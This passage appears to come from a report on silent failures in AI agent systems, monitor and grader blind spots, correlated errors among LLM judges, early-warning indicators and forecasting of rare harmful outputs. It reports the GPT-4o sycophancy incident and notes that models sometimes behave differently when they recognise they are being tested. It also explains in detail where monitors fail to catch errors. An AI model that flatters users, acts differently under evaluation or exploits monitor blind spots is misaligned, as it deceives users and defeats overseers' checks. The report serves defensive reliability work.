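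None of these figures estimates how often agents fail silently in ordinary use. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find new patterns of failure, not to represent normal programming work, and their agents' tools hadn't broken. To estimate the rate for a particular agent, an operator would have to check a random sample of its finished runs, including those that seem to have gone well.

### Is the disorder inevitable?

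*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that failures like these are inevitable unless something outside the agents keeps them in order. It lists 22 properties of such systems, including the ambiguity of language and the loss of information whenever one agent briefs another. From these it derives an "entropy principle", which holds that disorder grows exponentially with the number of interaction rounds t:

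S(t) = S₀ · e^(αt)

S is a weighted average of three losses: information lost between agents, tasks done incorrectly, and inconsistency between sessions. S₀ is its starting value and α is the growth rate.

The paper has some evidence of decline over time. Its agents followed established rules 94% of the time in their first 10 sessions, but only 61% by sessions 180 to 200. An operator could track a decline this serious, but two averages aren't enough to show that the problem grows exponentially.

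The paper's data on longer chains of agents better fit a simpler explanation, in which each step after the first preserves 85% of what it receives. Consistency was 100% after one step, 87% after two, 74% after three, 52% after five and 24% after ten. The explanation predicts 85%, 72%, 52% and 23% for the steps after the first. Small errors add up in the same way in long tasks. The loss per step gets smaller along the chain, whereas exponential growth would make it larger. The figures also describe longer chains rather than older systems, so they don't imply that a two-step chain will get worse next month.

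The formula has other problems. S can't exceed 1, so it can't grow exponentially for long. The text gives α as 0.0046, which would double the disorder every 150 rounds, but a chart gives 0.040 for unprotected systems, which would double it every 17. The paper also claims that more complex systems become disordered faster, but in one of its tests, where some programs read a file while others wrote to it, the rate of corrupted data fell from 34% with two programs to 7% with ten.

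When agents had to confirm what they had received, they preserved 100% of the information in every relay test. This is consistent with the argument, which covers only systems without outside controls. But then "inevitable" means little more than that agents lose information when nothing checks their messages. That doesn't explain why an API would ignore a misnamed filter the first time an agent uses it.

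### Which tool failures give notice

Some tool failures can be dated in advance. If a provider announces that it will rename a filter on March 1, the operator has until then to update the agent, even if the agent's own records show little change before that date. The announcement may be the only warning, because an API that ignores unknown filters will accept the old name after March 1 and return unfiltered results with a success code.

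A harness can read a file's date, but age is a poor guide to whether a document is outdated, just as it was a poor guide for most aircraft parts. A rule may stay in force for ten years or become obsolete within a month. The travel deadline in the document assistant's files became wrong on the day the company changed the rule. Checking whether a newer version exists is more informative, as long as the people who change the rules also update the files.

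Rising retries can give a warning if a tool returns errors before it starts failing silently. For example, if a search service times out more and more often until the harness switches to an old copy of the data, a chart of timeouts would show the problem developing. Similarly, a count of remaining requests could have given some warning in Wu's "502" incident, where daytime jobs used up a backup service's free allowance before the evening job needed it. But retries don't increase when a tool reports success with a wrong answer, so a low retry rate is not evidence that the answers are right.

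When an agent misnames a filter, a scraped text contains a malformed character or a model skips a line, there may be no earlier sign to measure, because these failures happen on the first request that meets the right conditions.

Operators can find many of these weaknesses before an agent encounters them. Li and colleagues identified risky fields by reading the published schemas, without sending any requests. An operator can also send an API a filter with an invented name and check whether the API returns an error. This test shows whether the API would report such a mistake by an agent, but it doesn't predict when an agent will make one.

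## Blind spots in monitors and evaluations

Operators can test a tool by sending it a deliberately bad request. They have reason to test their monitors too, because a monitor can run on schedule and report accurate measurements while the system it tracks is failing.

A monitor has a blind spot for a set of failures if its readings have the same distribution during those failures as when the system is healthy. In the earlier bank example, input monitoring had a blind spot for frauds that exactly imitated ordinary purchases, and more readings would not have helped. But if a monitor is merely insensitive, its readings change slightly during failures, and a large enough sample will show the change.

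*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether language models notice errors made by agents that look up test results and order drugs in simulated hospital records. Ghafouri took runs in which the agent had done everything right, made copies with one planted error each, and had six language models grade both versions. Some errors, such as ordering a drug without first checking the patient's blood test, left the agent's final answer unchanged. When the graders saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and almost exactly the same share of the runs with these errors, so their verdicts gave no information about whether such an error was present.

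Ghafouri therefore takes the share of faulty copies that a grader flags and subtracts the share of correct originals it flags. This difference, called paired discrimination, is 0 in a blind spot and 1 for a perfect grader.

### A formal definition and its test case

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines a similar property for everything an operator measures. A failing system shows evaluation blindness if two conditions hold:

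1. The measurement has the same distribution as in a healthy system, within some tolerance.
2. No other measurement in use can tell the two apart.

Bajaj calls blindness to a failure incidental if the system already produces signals that would reveal the failure but nobody measures them, and structural if no use of the available signals could reveal it. An operator can fix incidental blindness by adding a monitor, but fixing structural blindness requires new information, such as what a bank learns by phoning customers about purchases that look ordinary.

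Structural and incidental blindness can be hard to tell apart. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. TRL used an average over a whole sequence where it should have used a separate value for each token. Training loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the published method. But Bajaj also writes that an audit of the per-token values would have revealed it. Since TRL needed those values to calculate the average, this looks more like incidental blindness.

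Bajaj illustrates the definition with a case from Pandey (2026), *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, who simulated 100 outputs a week from a system such as a recommendation service. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of outputs fell 6.5-fold. Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread over categories, with a maximum of 1. The last column is recalculated from Pandey's figures.

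| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy | Entropy, as Pandey reports it | Entropy relative to all 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The case meets Bajaj's first condition. With 100 outputs, an accuracy of 0.87 typically varies by more than three percentage points by chance, so a drop of two points means nothing. It meets the second condition only as long as nobody counts the categories. Anyone who did would have noticed the change in week 3, so the blindness is incidental and easy to cure. (The fall from 20 categories to 3 is also closer to 6.7-fold.)

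Pandey's proposed entropy alarm can miss the loss of categories. In week 4 the system had lost 12 of its 20 categories, but the reported entropy was as high as in the healthy weeks. The entropy of eight categories could be at most 0.69 if divided by the maximum for all 20, so Pandey must have divided by the maximum for the categories still in use. Entropy calculated this way measures only how evenly the remaining categories are used.

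Pandey set the accuracy figures in the simulation, which also weakens the case as evidence. The simulation shows that variety can fall while accuracy does not, but not how often this happens. Pandey also writes that entropy falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does, which would make it a useful early warning. But accuracy never fell in the simulation, so there is no lead time to measure, and Pandey gives no figures for the production systems behind the claim.

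### The study of seven failure modes

Bajaj also cites Pandey's finding that no standard metric detected more than two of seven ways in which agents fail in production. This sounds like the result of an experiment, but it comes from a table in which Pandey judged what each metric would detect. The table covers accuracy, two measures of how closely a text matches a reference answer (ROUGE and BERTScore), and two benchmarks (AgentBench and MT-Bench). None of them gets full marks for any failure mode:

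| Failure mode | Standard measures that Pandey credits with partial detection | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake spreads through later steps, which all look consistent | Accuracy, AgentBench | Yes |
| A tool returns old or incomplete data without an error | None | Yes |
| Outputs narrow to a few patterns | None | Yes |
| The same request gets different decisions through different entry points | MT-Bench | No |
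| The decision is right but the explanation is wrong | None | Yes |
| Under heavy load, the system skips steps to answer in time | Accuracy | No |
| The system improves a substitute goal, such as clicks, at the expense of the real one | None | No |

The four simulations used artificial data that Pandey designed to resemble failures seen in production, so they can't show whether standard metrics would miss those failures in a real system. The table is still a useful list of things to check, and some of its gaps follow from what the metrics measure. For instance, accuracy counts a correct decision as a success even if the explanation for it is wrong.

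Bajaj's own collection of incidents is better evidence that such failures occur. Among 36 incidents from court documents, regulators and other public sources, 19 set off no alert, and people found them through audits, reviews or complaints. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for evaluation failures, of which there were only five. Bajaj classified the incidents, and Pandey, the independent annotator, agreed with all 20 classifications in a sample. Public records overrepresent harmful incidents, so the share of silent ones is weak evidence of how often everyday failures are silent.

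### Four causes of blind spots

**The monitor measures the wrong quantity.** Ghafouri's tasks came from a benchmark whose automatic grader checks the answer and the orders the agent submits, but not what the agent looked up first. The grader caught all 378 planted errors of seven kinds but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Its overall detection rate was 91%, even though it missed one kind of error every time.

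A measurement of the wrong quantity can improve even as the system gets worse. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained afterward that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Because people often like flattery, user approval can rise as a model becomes more sycophantic. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, and the programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over their judgment.

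**An average can hide failures in a small group.** Pandey describes a system that mixed up clients with near-duplicate records. Every later step used the wrong client's profile and passed its own checks, and nobody noticed for several days. Suppose such clients make up 2% of the total, and an update lowers accuracy for them from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy then drops by one point, which takes about 14,000 test cases per version to detect reliably. If the same update makes the system 1.02 points more accurate for everyone else, overall accuracy doesn't change, so measuring it won't reveal the failure however many cases are tested.

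**The monitor shares a fault with the system.** Suppose the company with the document assistant adds a second model to check the answers, and this model uses the same search tool. It finds the same outdated file, reads "60 days" and approves the answer. Two models with no software in common can also share a fault if similar training has given them the same misconception.

**A monitor can stop working without warning.** Maintenance engineers call this a hidden failure. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a commercial system that answers questions from databases and gives each answer a confidence score. One part of the score was supposed to reflect whether the numbers in the answer matched the data, but it equaled 1 whenever the system calculated it, so it could not reveal a mismatch. The damage was small because a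 separate rule penalized unsupported numbers.

A broken monitor can also give readings that vary and look plausible. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that an answer-extraction program misread wordy responses, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points until Chen regraded everything. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found identical results ranked in opposite orders because of disagreement over whether a high score was good or bad.

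### Why a second monitor may add little

Engineers guard against a blind spot by adding another monitor, which works well if the two miss different failures. But a common-cause failure disables several safeguards at once. For example, the Boeing 787's four generator control units could all shut down together because they had the same bug.

Suppose two monitors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of failures, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the share that both miss:

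joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each monitor misses 10%, the square root equals 0.09:

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
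| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor still catches almost half of the failures that the first one misses. But an operator who assumed the monitors were independent would expect 1 undetected failure in 100, when the actual rate is 5.5 in 100.

Chen proves that with three monitors, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate how often all three will miss the same failure. If each monitor misses 10% of failures and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. The operator has to count how often all three miss the same failure.

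### How often language models make the same mistakes

Companies often use language models to check other language models, which works less well when the models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Models used as graders also inflated the scores of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves.

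Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another when used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Pairs of judges were both wrong in roughly 5% of cases, 7.7 times the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent.

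Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a large panel is worth. If *k* graders have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent graders. Kohli's nine graders came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

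A mistake in the answer key can also make every model appear to fail together. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review chip designs. All 12 failed on only one design, and the cause was a mismatch between its written specification and the supposedly correct design. But bad answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

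Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. They tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the same activity, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

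In Hossain's study, adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, raising it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent graders to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A more diverse panel can be less accurate if the added models make many mistakes.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, both must be wrong about the false one. The method can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent with each other.

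### How reliable model graders are

In Ghafouri's experiments, the information graders could see mattered far more than the wording of their instructions. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, paired discrimination was about zero when graders saw only the answer. It rose to almost 0.5 when they also saw the agent's actions, and to about 0.8 when they saw the data returned from the hospital records. False alarms fell from more than half of correct runs to 7%.

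When the agent misreported a value from the records, the error was hard to catch even with everything in view. Discrimination was only 0.45, and showing graders the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching it. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader had detected that the value contradicted the record but still approved the run. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general models missed none.

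Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 run in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would be correct. If 5 in 100 did, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

Mahmud's chip-design reviewers also raised too many false alarms. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of correct ones. Asking the same model five times and taking a vote didn't help, because over 90% of designs got five identical verdicts. Having the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict improved the accuracy of three weaker reviewers by 11 to 16 points. When these reviewers gave the verdict first, they sometimes reasoned to the opposite conclusion afterward but left the verdict unchanged.

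### Tests that stop being informative

An evaluation can develop a blind spot as models improve, even if the evaluation itself stays the same. Suppose a test has 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, and a model passes all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. If the model loses the ability to do hard tasks, its score drops from 97.5% to 95%, but a customer who needs only hard tasks sees success fall from 50% to zero. Such a test is saturated, meaning that most of its tasks no longer distinguish a good model from a worse one. The best result in Mahmud's study was 98.2% correct, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Mahmud offers a separate set of the 22 hardest designs for testing future models.

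Leaked test questions have a similar effect, because a model can recall answers that were in its training data. Suppose half of a test has leaked and the model gets that half right from memory. If it can solve 60% of new tasks, it scores 80%. If its real ability later falls to 40%, it still scores 70%, so the leak inflates the score and hides half of the decline. Bajaj points out that the measurements developers normally make during training don't distinguish recall from real improvement. To tell them apart, developers need questions written after they collected the training data.

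Tests can also miss failures because they differ too much from real use. Anthropic's tests missed the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, partly because the bug affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. Pandey notes that AgentBench assumes tools are always available, so it can't show how an agent behaves when one fails. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

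### Finding blind spots by planting faults

Operators can look for blind spots that don't show in a monitor's readings by planting known faults and counting how many the monitor catches. Ghafouri used this method to find that the benchmark's grader accepted every skipped laboratory check. A set of fixed rules caught all the skipped checks but none of the wrong medical codes, which most of the model graders caught. Together, the rules and a majority of the graders caught 97% of the 416 planted errors. Planting faults also reveals when a monitor has stopped working, because it will catch none of them.

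The number of errors a monitor catches needs to be compared with how often it flags unaltered cases. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct database answers, and 70% to 100% of the altered answers were withheld based on the confidence score, depending on the kind of error. But 33% to 42% of the same answers had already been withheld before the errors were added.

A more serious limitation is that people can plant only faults they have thought of. The same confidence score withheld just 43.7% of the system's own wrong answers, along with 35.7% of its correct ones. Many of the planted errors were of the kinds its checks were designed to catch, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist. The model rarely made that mistake, and more often misunderstood the question and correctly answered a different one.

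Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 chip designs. In total, the 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug typically changed one visible symbol, while most of the real ones came from language models and were in code written to look right. In *DataTrace* (2026), a study of faults in data processing, the planted faults and the real incidents shared no category, though there were only ten real incidents.

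More realistic faults narrow this gap. *CatchBench* (2026) requires that each planted fault match a documented failure of real agents, that it leave no sign that it was planted, and that people confirm it is a real fault. Operators can also replay their own past incidents. Neither approach covers kinds of failure that nobody has documented. Suppose a monitor catches 97% of failures of the kinds an operator has planted, but 40% of real failures are of other kinds, and it catches 10% of those. It then catches about 62% of all real failures, and the results from the planted faults would not reveal the difference.

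To find new kinds of failure, someone has to examine real cases that the monitor has passed. Ghafouri applied the fixed rules to 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In nine of them, the agent was right to order nothing but hadn't looked up the test result that would justify that decision. Even this search could find only errors that Ghafouri had written a rule for.

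## Can warning indicators for AI be built?

A monitor that catches planted faults can tell an operator that something has gone wrong. A warning indicator has to do this beforehand, and the case that anyone can build one for AI rests on five premises:

1. Some quantity changes before the failure.
2. The operator can measure it while the system is in use.
3. The lead time is longer than the time needed to respond.
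4. False alarms are rare enough to live with.
5. The link between the quantity and the failure still holds for the next version of the model.

All five premises must hold for the same quantity. Maintenance engineers require much the same of an inspection, except for the fifth premise, which is rarely a problem for equipment such as pumps because the design may stay the same for decades.

Most of the recent experiments involve agents. An agent's run can last dozens of steps, which leaves time for a warning sign to appear before the run ends. Researchers usually evaluate such a sign by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect indicator gives 1.

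### Hard tasks and failing runs

Published failure predictors often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores may mostly reflect the predictors' ability to identify hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. But it uses no information about individual runs, so it can't distinguish failures from successes among the ten attempts at either task.

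To remove this effect, the researchers compared only runs in which the same model attempted the same task. In about 80,000 runs by three older Llama models, a predictor based on the agent's behavior had an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty, where 0.5 is chance level. In about 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of chance from the second turn to the twentieth.

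Reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, helped little. Probes, simple classifiers trained on these activations, averaged an AUROC of 0.51 (0.5 is chance) on each of two models. For one of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with probes. In a crafting game and a simulated online shop, the probes predicted failure from the first round, when the agents' visible behavior still revealed little. Stopping the runs that the probes predicted would fail saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment, with a target of stopping no more than 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. But the models had only 1.7 to 7 billion weights, and Ruan and colleagues scored the probes across different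 tasks, so the probes may have recognized hard tasks as well as failing runs.

Predicting which tasks will be hard is useful. In a simulation with a budget of 2 million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi's group solved 162 tasks when they chose them by expected difficulty and cost, but only 53 when they took them in order. These predictions are little help against silent degradation, though, because a task is as hard on an ordinary day as on the day before a fault.

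The first premise has better support later in a run, and perhaps for failures that start with one bad episode. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a conversation by its worst sign of trouble: surprising word choices, repetition, a tool result that doesn't fit the request, or a user's reply that doesn't fit the agent's message. The overall score emphasizes the worst steps, since an average would dilute a single disastrous one. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, this raised the AUROC by up to 37% over earlier measures. But on the same benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a median AUROC of 0.855 just by counting how often the agent had failed the same task on other attempts.

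### What an operator can measure

An indicator that works in a laboratory may be unavailable to the people who need it. A company that rents a model from its developer usually can't read the activations and may not get the token probabilities either.

Researchers also sometimes test predictors using information that nobody has during a run. A common method is to test a predictor a quarter of the way through each run, but an operator can't know where that point is until the run has ended. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published predictor, its AUROC was 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61, so knowing how long the run would last accounted for much of the predictor's apparent predictive power.

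The second premise still holds despite these objections because some signals need no special access. Anyone can ask a model how confident it is. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a web-browsing agent's observable steps to predict whether the agent will fail. The monitor is trained on past runs in which researchers marked the first serious error that the agent never corrected. It detects a failed step, which is a precursor to failure of the whole task. Developers can also read their own models' activations and could warn customers.

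### Signals that come at the last step

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how early an agent's uncertainty becomes informative. Five open models searched the web to answer difficult questions, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure computed from token probabilities averaged more than 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

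This may be because the agents often change direction. On one set of questions, they changed search strategy at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent that has low confidence in its current search may drop it and find the answer elsewhere, so its early confidence is often about a search it later abandons.

Stated confidence was also far too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Suppose an operator had treated any confidence below 80 as a prediction of failure:

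| When the operator checks | Alarms that are right | Failed runs that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 68% | 62% |
| At the last step | 95% | 46% |

The alarm was right 68% of the time, but 62% of all runs failed, so an alarm that went off at random would have been right almost as often.

Signals came earlier when the agents worked at a command line. Three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through these tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because changes to files persist, which makes an early mistake harder to recover from than a bad search. Some of this may again reflect differences in task difficulty.

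A signal at the last step detects that the agent has probably failed, but it can still come before any harm, because the harness needs only a moment to hold the answer back. In Li's experiments, starting again after a low-confidence answer gave higher accuracy, for a similar number of steps, than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped. The third premise therefore holds for a wrong answer that the harness can still withhold, but not for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

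Disagreement between repeated answers can also be measured only once the answers are finished, so it detects failures but can't warn of them in advance. Li's group ran each task eight times and measured how much the final answers varied. The better measures of disagreement had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.86, usually somewhat lower than stated confidence, and needed eight times as many runs. This method misses mistakes that an agent makes consistently.

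### When most alarms are false

Suppose an indicator catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. If 1 case in 1,000 fails, 100,000 cases include 100 failures, and the indicator catches 90 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms among the other 99,900 cases. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, correspond to real failures.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of failure are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely in a failing case as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. If a second check of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the odds are multiplied by 90 again, to about 8 to 1.

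Independence matters enormously here. The table uses the formula for correlated misses from the section on monitors, applied to both true and false alarms. It assumes that the operator acts only if both checks give an alarm:

| Checks | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two, correlation 0.1 | 82 | 109 | 43% |
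| Two, correlation 0.5 | 86 | 504 | 14% |

A second check is hardly worth having if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first. Three leading language models had an average error correlation of 0.56 when they judged the same answers, so another model may be a poor choice for the second check. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against multiplying failure rates for agents that use the same model, because such agents often fail together.

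A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different information, for example by querying the database that the agent was supposed to update. It can also be labor-intensive, such as review by a person, because it has to cover only the 1,089 alarms and not all 100,000 cases.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what each alarm requires the operator to do. If 8% of alarms are real, the operator responds about 12 times for every real failure. This is worthwhile if the burden of each response is less than a twelfth of the harm a response prevents when the failure is real. Rereading a contract before signing it would easily meet this condition, but halting a factory might not.

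Stopping an agent because of a false alarm throws away work that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of varying quality to find out when stopping runs early would increase the number of tasks solved. The monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. They also cite an experiment in which a monitor predicted failures well on recorded runs, but acting on its alarms lowered the success rate because it disrupted runs that were going well.

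A monitor can stop runs that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues offer the best remedy, which is to limit in advance how often this may happen. The operator chooses what share of successful runs must be allowed to finish, say 98%, and tests the monitor on runs with known outcomes. The limit has to cover the whole run, because two checks that each allow 98% of successful runs to finish may together allow only 96% if they stop different ones.

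Proving that a monitor meets such a limit takes a lot of data. Suppose a monitor spares all *n* successful runs in a test. If its true survival rate were *s*, the chance of this would be *s*ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the operator has to rule out any rate for which that chance exceeds 5%, so the highest rate that the test can support is

*s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ruan and colleagues calculate that a 98% guarantee requires 149 successful runs and a 99% guarantee requires 299. By the same formula, 99.9% would take about 3,000. These are minimums, since a single false alarm in the test would raise them. Stricter guarantees also save fewer tokens. In Ruan's experiments, the savings fell from 25–60% of tokens to 7–32% when the target rose from 90% to 97%.

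### Does the link survive an update?

A developer may replace a model before anyone has learned what its failures look like. An indicator that worked on the old model could be useless on the new one. The operator might not notice, because an indicator that can't detect failures stays silent, just as a working one does when the system is healthy.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that failures were harder to predict in the more capable ones. Within the same task, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because each model attempted a task only about three times, and the models differ in more than capability. Still, an indicator developed on last year's model may well be less informative on this year's.

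An operator can retest the indicator after every update, but this is slow if failures are rare. Measuring a coverage of 90% to within about 6 percentage points takes 100 failures. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, someone would have to find those failures among 100,000 runs. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day produces that many runs in ten days, but it may not have correct answers to check any of them against.

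The safer indicators are quantities linked to failure by how the system works, such as input length, free disk space or the number of requests left in a quota. They still work after the model is updated because they measure its surroundings. For the same reason, they can't warn of mistakes in the model's reasoning.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use canary tasks, which are fixed tasks with known answers that the operator sends through the live system every day. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the signs of drift. A wrong answer to a canary task is itself a failure, so the operator doesn't have to learn how some other quantity relates to failure.

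Suppose an operator runs 200 canary tasks a day, and a fault lowers the pass rate from its normal 90% to 87%. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%, one day's results reveal the fault only about 29% of the time, but a week's pooled results reveal it about 94% of the time. Canary tasks can therefore detect a modest fault within days. They forecast a failure only if the decline is gradual and the operator reacts before it becomes serious. They also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

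### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

Before release, developers can forecast how often some failures will happen, but not when. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still do something dangerous once in a million requests, and a popular service receives a million requests quickly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare harmful outputs with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They first measure the chance that a particular request will produce a particular harmful output. That chance is tiny for most requests, but they can measure it even if the harmful output never appears in a test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests in the test set to the riskiest request in a much larger set.

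The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the output (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method lets it shrink by a third again at each further step:

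| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest risk from any single request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast of the highest risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was that close 86% of the time. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

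An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for a developer to know whether to expect one incident a year or thousands. But in most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer would have required a huge number of samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the risk of rare harmful answers with fewer samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create this version by altering the model's activations, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. They could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model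 would probably contain no harmful answers.

Harmful answers are more common than ordinary tests suggest. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

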